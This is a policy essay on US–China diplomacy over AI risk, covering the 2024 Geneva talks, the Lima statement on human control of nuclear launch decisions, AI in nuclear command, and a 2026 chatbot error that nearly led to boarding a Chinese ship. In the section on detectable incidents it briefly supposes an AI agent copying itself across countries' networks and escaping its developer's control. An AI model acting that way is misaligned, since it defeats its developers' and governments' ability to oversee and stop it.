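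A national government often doesn't know enough to decide whether to report an incident. News of an outbreak has to pass from a clinic through several layers of officials, and *Investigating the barriers and enablers to outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* distinguishes a state's ability to get that news to the national government from its willingness to share it internationally. Officials at each layer may expect to be blamed. Chernobyl's director reported low radiation readings to his superiors. Police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned colleagues about the new pneumonia, and the city's mayor later said on state television that he could not release information without authorisation from above. A treaty binds the national government, but it can do little for a local official who is afraid to report. News of an AI incident would have to start inside a company,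 where an engineer's managers may worry about customers and share prices.

It also helps if governments can send the notice to a neutral body. In May 1986, Moscow invited the IAEA's director general to fly over the ruined reactor. Inviting an American official would have been much harder. An international body can also ask awkward questions routinely, as WHO did on January 1, 2020, without one rival accusing another. However, neither China nor the United States now treats WHO as quite neutral. China's health commission blamed the findings of WHO's advisers on "manipulation and influence from certain countries", and the United States has left the organization. No international body does this for AI incidents, and the channel agreed in September 2026 connects only the two governments.

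### Which AI incidents other countries could detect

Reporting treaties are unusually well suited to radiation and viruses because both cross borders on their own and scientists in other countries can detect them. Sweden worked out without Soviet help that a reactor had failed. In January 2020, a traveller from Wuhan fell ill in Thailand, and Thai doctors could study the case directly.

Other countries could also detect some AI incidents on their own. If an AI agent copied itself to networks in several countries, its victims could find it on their machines and compare samples, much as laboratories compare viruses. A dangerous fault in a widely used model would be present wherever the model was used, and if the developer had published the weights, researchers in both Beijing and Washington could reproduce it. A government could delay discovery of such an incident by a few days at most, so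 it would have little to gain by not reporting it.

But the evidence would be easier to fake than the path of a radioactive cloud, because an intruder can rent servers in a third country and use someone else's tools. Even a full record of an agent's actions may not show whether anyone intended them, as in the earlier example of the Chinese port. Europe had a similar difficulty with the ruthenium, though nobody suspected an attack.

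Other AI incidents leave nothing for other countries to measure. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the original in place, and another country might learn of the theft only when someone uses the copy. If an agent escapes its developer's control and staff catch it inside the company's network, outsiders may never hear of it. A false alarm in a military command is visible only if forces move, which they won't if an officer spots the error in time. A government could probably keep such events secret for years, as Moscow did with the 1957 explosion.

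These incidents are also the riskiest to report. Sweden could not have used news of the Chernobyl reactor fire to harm the Soviet Union, whereas a rival could exploit the details of a stolen model. A government might still report the theft if the stolen copy were running on servers that only the rival could shut down.

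## The 2024 Geneva talks on AI

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside in November 2023, they agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. *Biden, Xi meeting yields new cooperation* (Chalfant, 2023) listed the agreement alongside the return of military contacts and a deal to curb fentanyl. The two governments described the planned talks differently from the start. Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023) announced government talks on AI in general, which could easily include the trade in chips, while Washington wanted experts to discuss the risks of advanced AI systems.

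According to a Los Angeles Times report, *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, seemed convinced at Woodside that the two capitals needed an emergency channel for AI. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper he believed they were convinced "at a conceptual level" but felt much less urgency than the Americans did. These recollections date from 2026, when Washington was trying to revive the idea. Neither government announced plans for an emergency channel in 2023.

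Arranging a meeting took six months. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Wang agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold one, according to Martina and Hunnicutt's *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*. On May 13, the day before the session, each government published an agenda. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024) limited the talks to how the two governments understood and dealt with the risks of advanced systems. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) listed technological risks, global governance and "other issues of respective concern".

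The last item allowed China to raise its main grievance, the restrictions the United States had imposed in October 2022 on sales to China of the high-end chips used for AI. The day before the meeting, American officials told reporters that such policies were "not up for negotiation", the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. The dispute over the restrictions then dominated the session.

The same officials tried to lower expectations, saying they expected no joint statement and ruling out joint research, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss ‘AI Risk’* (2024). Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024) quotes one of them comparing the meeting to Cold War contacts with the Soviet Union and saying that communication on critical risks could make the world safer. Another gave the South China Morning Post a more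 practical reason for the talks, saying that other countries would take American views on AI safety more seriously if Washington was seen to be engaging with Beijing.

### The two delegations

Tarun Chhabra, the National Security Council's senior director for technology and national security, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American delegation. It included officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls.

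Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the other side, according to a translation of the ministry's account by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy. His delegation came from six bodies:

- the foreign ministry
- the Ministry of Science and Technology
- the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy
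- the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet
- the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology
- the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission, which Wang Yi directed

American commentators have emphasized the mismatch between the delegations. Singer's *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) says that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The Institute for Peace & Diplomacy's *When Guardrails Become the Stakes* (2026) repeats a similar account by the American analyst Chris McGuire. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argues that sending diplomats instead of engineers and scientists greatly limited the substance of the talks.

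The difference between the delegations was larger than it looks on paper, because the leader of a delegation decides what it spends its time on. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology or the economy, including one that regulates chatbots, and the two heads of the American delegation were also policy officials. Yang's department, however, managed relations with the United States and saw AI as one item in a long dispute, with the chip controls at the top. Chhabra had helped to design those controls and could have discussed them better than almost anyone, but his government had ruled out negotiating over them.

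Breaking Defense described the leaders of the American delegation as mid-tier officials. Officials at that level can explore an idea but seldom commit a government to it. Neither government's published list of participants included its defence ministry, although both would presumably need those ministries in an AI emergency that looked like an attack.

### The two readouts

Each government issued a summary, or readout, on May 15. The White House released the American one, and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) carries the Chinese one in English.

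| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | "In-depth, professional and constructive" |
| Risks | Each side's approach to AI safety and risk management | AI's risks, ways to govern it and ways to promote its development |
| International rules | A global consensus that AI should be safe, secure and trustworthy | A global framework, with the United Nations as the "main channel" |
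| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and repression" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open on AI risk and safety | Carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* identified the two complaints as signs of tension. Washington objected to how China used AI, and American officials had told reporters beforehand that they were worried about its military and security uses. Beijing objected to the US chip controls. Both complaints concerned deliberate actions, so using a crisis channel to notify each other of accidents would not have helped with either.

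The disagreement about the United Nations was milder. China prefers to settle rules for AI in a body where poorer countries have a vote, and its proposals call on the West to share AI technology with those countries. Officials in Washington tend to favour dealing with Beijing directly, according to an Economist article, *America and China are weighing co-operation and competition*. But less than two months before the Geneva talks, the General Assembly had adopted without a vote an American resolution on AI that China co-sponsored. The two sides had therefore already agreed at the UN on much of what they could agree on in Geneva. The American readout of the talks uses the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which also appears in the resolution's title.

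Neither side offered the other anything it wanted. The United States kept its chip controls, and China announced no limits on the AI uses that worried U.S. officials. Neither promised to report an accident with its own systems or named an office that the other could call. They didn't set a date for another meeting.

### What happened in the room

Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans arrived with high hopes, but that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to export controls. In The Economist's harsher account, people familiar with the talks said the Chinese officials refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its controls on advanced chips.

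The difference between these versions matters because evidence might persuade officials who find a danger far-fetched, while officials who are withholding a discussion as a bargaining chip want a concession first. The milder version fits the rest of the record better. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, which they could hardly have done if one of them had refused to talk about risk at all. Still, Sullivan wasn't on the delegation, and the former officials who have described the talks under their own names are American.

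Sullivan thinks the Chinese scepticism was real. He told the Los Angeles Times that officials in Beijing saw loss of control as rather abstract and not very relevant to how China was using AI, which was mainly to improve particular industries. He said they also naturally suspect a trap in any American proposal to limit a capability. Tong Zhao, an expert on nuclear arms control at the Carnegie Endowment, told The Economist that Chinese strategists generally distrust agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. According to the magazine, the unequal treaties that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have also left officials wary of deals that might slow the country's development.

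Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested in the most advanced AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely. He may well be right about the technologists, but a foreign ministry official could know less or have instructions to talk about chips. Beijing was also understandably unimpressed, because Washington was asking it to worry about the dangers of the most powerful systems while restricting the chips it needed to build them.

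It is unclear whether anyone in Geneva proposed a hotline or a system of incident notification. None of the participants' published accounts describes such a proposal. An American official had told reporters that it was worth "opening a channel for communication", but the context suggests that this meant the talks themselves. The Los Angeles Times wrote in 2026 of "reviving" talks on an emergency channel, which implies that such a channel was a goal of the 2024 effort. Even if an American delegate raised the idea, people who regarded the emergency as theoretical would have been hard to persuade. Less than three weeks after the session, Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, urged the two governments to create a hotline and suggested that they look to the past for models.

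### Why no second round followed

American officials and some Chinese experts had expected more rounds of talks. In *Keeping the genie bottled*, Sun and Zhang (2024) called the Geneva meeting a key measure for controlling risks and asked for a regular dialogue.

A second round of AI talks seemed likely for a while. Sullivan and Wang met in Beijing on August 27 and 28, 2024, and CGTN (2024) reported that they agreed to arrange that round "at an appropriate time", as well as a video call between military theatre commanders. The commanders spoke in September, but the AI delegations never met again under Biden.

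Neither government has explained why. The American election was ten weeks away, which left little time, and Chinese officials may have preferred to wait and see who they would be dealing with. These explanations are only partly convincing, because the two governments evidently had time in those same months to finish the human control statement, which both leaders wanted. In that statement, Biden and Xi affirmed in November that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

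A political rupture doesn't explain it either. Beijing suspended nuclear arms control talks in July over arms sales to Taiwan, but agreed to another AI round the following month. Soon after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a Singapore institute, warned that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the wider relationship, and singled out the Chinese complaint about American restrictions. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes that past efforts turned into airings of grievances or broke down over unrelated issues. The Geneva talks seem to have suffered mostly from grievances, which concerned an issue closely related to AI.

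The most likely reason there was no second session is that it would have repeated the first. The United States still refused to negotiate over its chip export controls, and it tightened them again in early December 2024. According to Sullivan, China thought it had plenty of time to deal with AI's dangers. Without an incident to discuss, neither side had much new to raise.

Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that he had urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that they did not seem particularly interested. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua CISS wrote in August 2026 that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation about AI. The next official conversation took place that September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

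### A failure or a first step

Singer concludes that the Geneva talks "failed to deliver meaningful progress". According to a commentary in Townhall (2026), the meeting "produced nothing because there was no leverage".

The lack of a joint statement is poor evidence for this view, because the Americans had said beforehand that they weren't seeking one. It is fairer to judge the meeting by the goals they did set, which were to exchange views on the technical risks and prepare for later rounds. The meeting came close to failing even by this modest standard, because the exchange was thin, by most accounts, and there were no later rounds.

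The point about leverage is weaker, because the United States could have offered to ease its chip controls, which China badly wanted, and decided not to. Singer thinks this was right, and would reject any deal that eased the controls in return for Chinese promises on safety. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, wants to combine a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. More pressure might eventually change Beijing's calculations, but in Geneva the existing controls mainly gave the Chinese delegates a different subject to raise.

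Defenders of the meeting say it began a process that led to the human control statement, which the two leaders made in Lima that November. The White House's summary of the Lima meeting presented their words on AI as building on the earlier dialogue. Sullivan calls Geneva an important step simply because it happened, but concedes that it had no significant results. The meeting did show that Beijing would send officials from half a dozen agencies to discuss AI risk with Americans, which it had never done before.

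The link between the Geneva talks and the statement is harder to establish. In The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026), Sullivan says that the wording took a year to negotiate, "from San Francisco to Peru", which would mean the effort began about six months before Geneva. On the eve of the session, American officials would not say whether nuclear weapons would come up, and neither readout mentions them. Sullivan and Wang also had a more senior channel, which was handling AI matters by August. The Geneva talks may have helped by making AI a normal subject for the two governments to discuss, but there is little sign that the delegates there negotiated the statement.

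The statement also did not require the kind of exchange that went badly in Geneva. Biden and Xi could each affirm a principle about his own country's nuclear weapons without agreeing on what counts as a dangerous AI failure or promising to tell the other about one.

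## The 2024 statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, on November 16, 2024, nine weeks before Biden left office. They signed no joint document. Each government published its own account of the meeting, and the statement on human control is one sentence in each.

According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), Biden and Xi affirmed the need for people to keep "control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The sentence in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) is the same, except that they stressed the need rather than affirmed it. Neither sentence mentions AI, and the subject is clear only because each appears in a paragraph about AI. In the Chinese-language report by 韩 and 杨 of Xinhua, the statement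 is the last clause of a long sentence on AI governance.

The two accounts differ more in what surrounds that sentence. In the American one, the leaders also affirmed the need to address AI's risks and improve its safety, and stressed that militaries should develop the technology "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account mentions neither point, only international cooperation and AI for good. Beijing has therefore publicly endorsed the nuclear sentence, while only Washington reports that the leaders agreed on the broader one about military AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, identified the nuclear sentence as the one notable development in an American readout that largely repeated the previous year's.

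### How Washington got the sentence

Days before the Woodside summit of November 2023, the *South China Morning Post* reported that the two leaders would pledge not to use AI to control nuclear warheads. They made no such pledge, and Jake Sullivan later recalled that agreeing on the wording took another year.

For much of 2024, Beijing seemed unwilling to commit to human control of nuclear launch decisions. The Washington Times (2024) reported that in June, six weeks after the Geneva talks, Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council disclosed that China did not accept the American policy on AI and nuclear use. According to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*, Chhabra described that policy as keeping autonomous systems away from any launch decision and said every country should sign up to it. Experts told GZERO that China had signalled at the UN that powerful weapons should stay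 under human control, but had avoided saying so officially and directly about nuclear weapons.

In September 2024, officials from nearly 100 countries met in Seoul to discuss military AI and produced a non-binding "Blueprint for Action". Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) reported that China attended but did not sign. Two months later, in Lima, Xi agreed to the statement on human control of nuclear launch decisions. A reporter asked Sullivan that day whether China's position had changed, according to the White House's *On the Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Sullivan replied that only Beijing could explain its decisions and added, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today."

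Xi may have agreed to the Lima sentence in November because the Americans were asking for less than the Seoul text had. The Seoul text called for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use, which includes the warning a leader receives and the order he sends. The Lima sentence covers only the decision itself. Neither government has said why Xi agreed, and he may also have disliked other parts of the Seoul document or preferred to make the concession to an American president rather than to a conference.

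### Where AI can enter nuclear command

Nuclear command is the chain of people and equipment from the satellite that detects a missile to the crew that launches one. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States. Officers need part of that time to confirm the warning and send the order, so a leader who wants to respond before the missile lands has perhaps ten minutes to decide. Any software that saves a minute elsewhere in the chain is therefore attractive, because it leaves the leader more time.

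| Step | What AI could do | How it could fail | Does the Lima sentence cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Find missile plumes or mobile launchers in satellite images | Mistake a reflection for a plume, or a lorry for a launcher | No |
| Warning | Combine satellite and radar data into a judgement that an attack has begun | Raise a false alarm with high confidence | No |
| Analysis | Estimate who launched, at what, and what they will do next | Read an exercise as preparation for war | No |
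| Advice | Rank the possible responses and predict the enemy's reply | Rank waiting too low, or leave it out | No |
| Decision | Choose whether to use nuclear weapons | Start a nuclear war that no person chose | Yes |
| Transmission | Route the order through damaged networks and match weapons to targets | Send a false order, or alter or delay a real one | Only if the failure amounts to a launch that nobody decided on |

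In practice, the steps overlap. A program that reports to a president that 40 missiles are coming and that his own silos will be destroyed in 12 minutes is both warning him and influencing his decision whether to launch.

The last row is hard to settle because the sentence doesn't specify which human must be in control, or when. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if a nuclear strike killed the leadership. By most accounts the system would have checked for signs of an attack and a loss of contact with Moscow, then left the final step to a few officers in a bunker. Those officers were human, so a modern Perimeter might satisfy the Lima wording. A government could even argue that a leader who instructs a machine in peacetime to retaliate under certain conditions has already made the decision. Few people would call that human control, but neither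 readout excludes it.

American commanders want to use AI in the steps before a launch decision. A few weeks before the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, who then led US Strategic Command, said that AI would help his staff handle data and give leaders more time, but that it must never make the decision for them. Both points are compatible with the statement.

### A leader who believes the machine

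On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he didn't fully trust the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. He was right; sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the warning.

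Petrov's story supports keeping people in charge, but his judgement depended on knowing the system's weaknesses and having a separate source to compare it with. An AI program that merged satellite and radar data into a single estimate could take away both advantages. An officer who saw "attack, 97 per cent" on a screen might be unable to tell which sensor the figure came from, or whether two apparently independent sensors were reflecting one error, and the president would know even less.

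*Automation bias* is people's tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence. Time pressure and a long record of correct suggestions from the machine both make it worse. A leader under these conditions could order a launch because of a faulty alarm and still comply fully with what Biden and Xi affirmed. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, notes that a growing body of research describes risks that promises of a human "in the loop" do not fully address.

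Governments may still have reason to use AI in warning systems. Software that recognised sunlight on clouds would have spared Petrov his decision, and a faster, more accurate warning gives a leader longer to think. But it is hard to know whether the software is accurate. Nobody has recordings of a large nuclear attack, so developers have to train and test it on simulations. It might do very well on those but badly on an event that nobody thought to simulate.

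Human control of launch decisions matters more for China than it used to. For decades China kept most of its warheads apart from its missiles, so its leaders could have launched few nuclear weapons quickly in response to a false alarm. The Pentagon now says the PLA is building the satellites, radars and ready missiles that would let it fire on warning of an attack.

### What the sentence is worth

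In *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, Nover called the statement a big victory for Biden. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) is more measured, describing the statement as the most significant advance in AI talks that had produced modest results.

The statement was the two countries' first shared position on a military use of AI. Sullivan defended it by saying that "you need to start somewhere", with a simple proposition that later talks could build on. He saw a long-term risk if two nuclear powers with advanced AI could not agree on anything about nuclear weapons or AI. A May 2026 commentary on the site of CNDP India, an Indian disarmament coalition, likewise argues that the statement mattered most because it showed that major powers could agree on the subject.

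The statement also has a practical benefit that doesn't depend on trust between the governments. An American or Chinese officer who thinks a proposed system gives software too much authority can now quote his own president against it. These arguments happen inside ministries, where foreigners can't see them, and the top leader's words carry weight there, perhaps more in Beijing than in Washington.

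A serious objection is that neither side can check that the other is keeping its word. Satellite photos of missile silos can't show whether a program recommends a launch or orders one, and the difference may be a few lines of code. No government would let a rival's inspectors read the software that controls its nuclear forces.

The statement also doesn't define control. The Arms Control Association distinguishes a human "in the loop", who must select and authorise a weapon's targets, from a human "on the loop", who can stop an automated action that will otherwise go ahead. Either government could say that the second arrangement qualifies as human control, though it could amount to very little control during a ten-minute crisis. Russia raised a similar objection in a comment to the UN in December 2024. It endorsed human control over weapons that use AI but opposed writing "meaningful human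 control" into international agreements, arguing that international law doesn't define the term.

One criticism of the statement is that Biden and Xi promised not to do something that neither wanted to do. Sullivan himself said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would give AI control of nuclear weapons. Xi has spent years bringing the PLA under his personal authority and is unlikely to give its most important decision to a computer. The statement is therefore weak evidence that either country would accept a limit on something it wanted to do. The criticism is correct, but this lack of interest was also the best reason to make the promise in 2024, because persuading a government to rule out a system it hasn't built is much easier than persuading it to dismantle one its generals have come to rely on.

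### Other governments' promises

Biden had already promised more than he and Xi affirmed together. In August 2022, the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would maintain human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, the phrase that reappeared in Seoul. Britain had separately promised that June to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI. In the US defence act for 2025, Congress adopted a narrower policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires "positive human actions". This policy concerns the step after the decision and does not cover the warning before it.

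| Commitment | Informing the decision | The decision | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Britain and France, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul blueprint, 2024 (China did not sign) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Biden and Xi in Lima, 2024 | No | Yes | Not clearly |
| US Congress, defence act for 2025 | No | Assumes that the president decides | Yes |

The wider promises have the same weakness as the Lima statement, because nobody has defined what human control over "informing" a decision would involve. An analyst who glances at an AI summary before forwarding it might count as exercising that control.

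Other nuclear powers have since made similar statements. China's arms control white paper of November 2025 calls for all relevant weapons systems to be under human control and for people to bear ultimate responsibility. India's foreign secretary said in February 2026 that decisions about nuclear weapons would remain under human control, and Pakistan has urged every nuclear state to endorse the principle.

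The agreement is more limited than this list suggests. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications, and the United States and Russia both voted against it. The Assembly voted on the subject again in 2026. The 2025 resolution dealt with whole command systems and came from states without nuclear weapons, so voting against it was not an endorsement of automated launches. But the votes against it show that governments that readily promise human control of the launch decision are much less willing to let others set rules for the rest of the command system.

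### From Lima to Shenzhen

When a reporter in Lima asked Sullivan whether he had any assurance that Donald Trump would carry out the AI agreement, he answered, "No, obviously not." Little happened over the next year and a half. According to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, China raised AI as a general area for cooperation when Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025, but the two leaders did not discuss it in depth and no talks followed. CNAS urged Trump to reaffirm human control and to let working-level experts discuss AI in nuclear operations.

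The Trump administration restated the American policy in its report to the NPT review conference in May 2026, promising to keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions. Like the 2022 promise, this one was unilateral. As of July, the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on how to put the principle into practice.

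Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence). He added that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

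The Chinese account doesn't confirm this. According to Xinhua, Xi said that the two countries should communicate more to prevent AI security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This is a broad principle, attributed only to Xi, and it doesn't mention military decisions. No White House text confirming Bessent's version had been found by late November either. The peace declaration that Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day promised dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). AI isn't in Croucher's list of the declaration's contents in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (2026).

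Bessent may have accurately described something the two leaders said in private, but there is a recent reason for caution. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* recounts that after visiting Beijing in May, Trump said he had received "a very positive response" on denuclearisation, while the Chinese foreign minister's statement on the visit did not mention nuclear arms control. In Lima, by contrast, both governments published the sentence, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it.

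If the Shenzhen understanding is real, it covers far more weapons than the Lima statement, because most military operations are non-nuclear. But it requires a human only to be "involved", which is weaker than "control". A general who approves an operation in the morning has been involved even if drones choose all the targets that afternoon. Bessent also first referred to "any" military decision, then limited the ban on autonomy to "major" actions. Most of the AI that armies are likely to use in the next few years would fall below that threshold, including software that picks targets for a single drone. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

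### Why a declaration is not a crisis channel

If Chinese warning software mistakes an American missile test for an attack and the PLA puts its nuclear forces on alert, American officials who believe the Lima statement can assume that Xi has not left the launch decision to the software. They still don't know whether Xi believes the alarm. The statement doesn't give them a number to call or require anyone in Beijing to tell them, and it didn't create a committee. CBS News reported that analysts thought the September 2026 agreements were useful because they set up working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

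A declaration could still make messages on a crisis channel easier to write and interpret. Since both leaders have affirmed that people decide on nuclear use, a duty officer can ask whether a person ordered an alert or a program triggered it, without seeming to accuse anyone. The two governments could put that question on a standard form. They could also adopt the duty in the 1971 US–Soviet accidents agreement to report unidentified objects detected by missile-warning systems, and extend it to AI failures in those systems. Officials would then have to agree on what counts as a failure, the sort of work CNAS wanted to give to experts.

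The promise could also make it harder for China or the United States to convince the other that one of its systems had acted without an order. When missiles move, foreign officials normally assume that someone gave an order, and the Lima statement reinforces that assumption. The government responsible would have to explain that something its president had ruled out had just happened, and the other side would have good reason to think it was lying.

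## AI incidents of 2026 as tests of a channel

In spring 2026, American officials nearly needed an explanation of this kind. During the US war with Iran, American forces were about to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East because an intelligence report wrongly stated that it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had produced the report with the help of a chatbot. CNN broke the story on September 18, days before Xi's state visit to Washington (Lillis and Cohen 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*).

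### From a query to a boarding party

According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the incident began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to help write up the answer in the military's usual intelligence format, and the report circulated among American forces.

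Commanders treated the report as accurate and planned to intercept the ship. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely at the underlying intelligence. They found that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo, and they called off the operation. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* adds that the ship continued its voyage. CNN could not determine what it was carrying.

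The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to the analyst, while most accounts attribute it to the chatbot. Both are fair, since the chatbot drew the conclusion and the analyst passed it on. The standard format then made the mistake harder to catch. Stanislav Petrov doubted the Soviet satellite warning in 1983 partly because he knew the system was new. The commanders in 2026, by contrast, apparently didn't know a chatbot was involved until somebody checked. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, and that American forces have no common rules for catching AI mistakes in targeting.

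CNN's whole account depends on four unnamed people. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces the passages in which CNN attributes its claims to them. All four described the plans to intercept the ship, two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said that planes were in the air. Only one called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The preparations are therefore better supported than the claim about war, which is one person's guess about how China would have reacted.

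Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. On September 24, with Xi in the United States, a reporter asked the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, Jiang Bin, about relations between the two militaries. According to the ministry's transcript (国防部, 2026), Jiang replied, without mentioning the ship, that China wanted more communication and proper management of differences.

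Chinese newspapers were more open. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026) quoted Shen Yi of Fudan University, who called cooperation on AI safety a practical requirement for crisis management. Shen said the priority was to stop technical failures from growing into security crises, and that cooperation need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data.

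### Before the operation

Nobody would have thought to use an AI incident channel before the operation, because nobody yet knew that AI was the problem. American officials believed they had a smuggling case, so any message to Beijing would have been a question about cargo, which they could have sent through the American embassy or the Defense Telephone Link.

Washington had asked Beijing a question like this before, in July 1993, when American officials said that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese container ship, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China investigated and denied it. The Americans did not believe the denial, and their ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* for weeks. Inspectors then searched it in a Saudi port, with American experts present, and found none of the chemicals. Washington refused to apologise, and many Chinese still resent the affair. But nobody boarded the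 ship by force, and the two governments had time to arrange a search that both could accept.

There were good reasons not to ask in 2026. If the report had been right, asking would have warned the smugglers, who could have changed course or thrown the cargo overboard. It might also have revealed that American agencies were intercepting messages about the ship, and a denial would have proved little.

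Still, a duty to ask Beijing first might have stopped the operation even without Beijing's help. Someone would have had to draft the question, and a superior would probably have asked how sure the analysts were before accusing China of nuclear smuggling. Officials would then have gone back to the underlying intelligence, where the error was, before any aircraft took off.

The United States already has a procedure for asking some other countries for permission to board ships. Under its agreements with Liberia, Panama and several other countries where many merchant ships are registered, American officials who suspect that a ship is carrying weapons of mass destruction contact a designated office. The office has a few hours to confirm the ship's registration and answer a request to board. China has no such agreement, and has stayed out of the American-led initiative that produced them because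 it doubts that the boardings are legal. But "Chinese ship" can also mean a Chinese-owned ship registered elsewhere. If this ship was registered in Panama, American officials could have contacted Panama's designated office rather than Beijing.

### During a boarding

If the boarding had gone ahead, the ship's captain could have called the owners by satellite phone within minutes. Beijing might then have learned from a shipping company that armed Americans had taken over a Chinese ship. China's navy has patrolled off Somalia since 2008 and has a base in Djibouti, so a Chinese warship might have been close enough to intervene.

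A useful American message at this point would have briefly told Beijing what the team was looking for, that the crew was safe, and that the ship could leave if the search found nothing. The Defense Telephone Link was the obvious line, since either side may ask for a crisis call without notice, although the other may refuse. The newer contacts between theatre commanders would have helped less, because they involve the American commander in the Pacific, while a different American headquarters runs operations in the Middle East. Ordinary ship-to-ship radio might have been the fastest way to warn a nearby Chinese warship.

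Judging by what happened after Belgrade and Hainan, Beijing would have received the message but put off any conversation until its leaders had decided what to say. The message would also have been harder to accept than Lyndon Johnson's about the *Liberty* in 1967. Johnson's planes were flying to help an American ship, but in 2026 Washington would have been asking China to tolerate the boarding of a Chinese ship, on evidence Washington didn't want to share. A call might have kept a Chinese captain from mistaking the aircraft for the start of a larger operation, but it would have done little to reduce Beijing's anger about the boarding.

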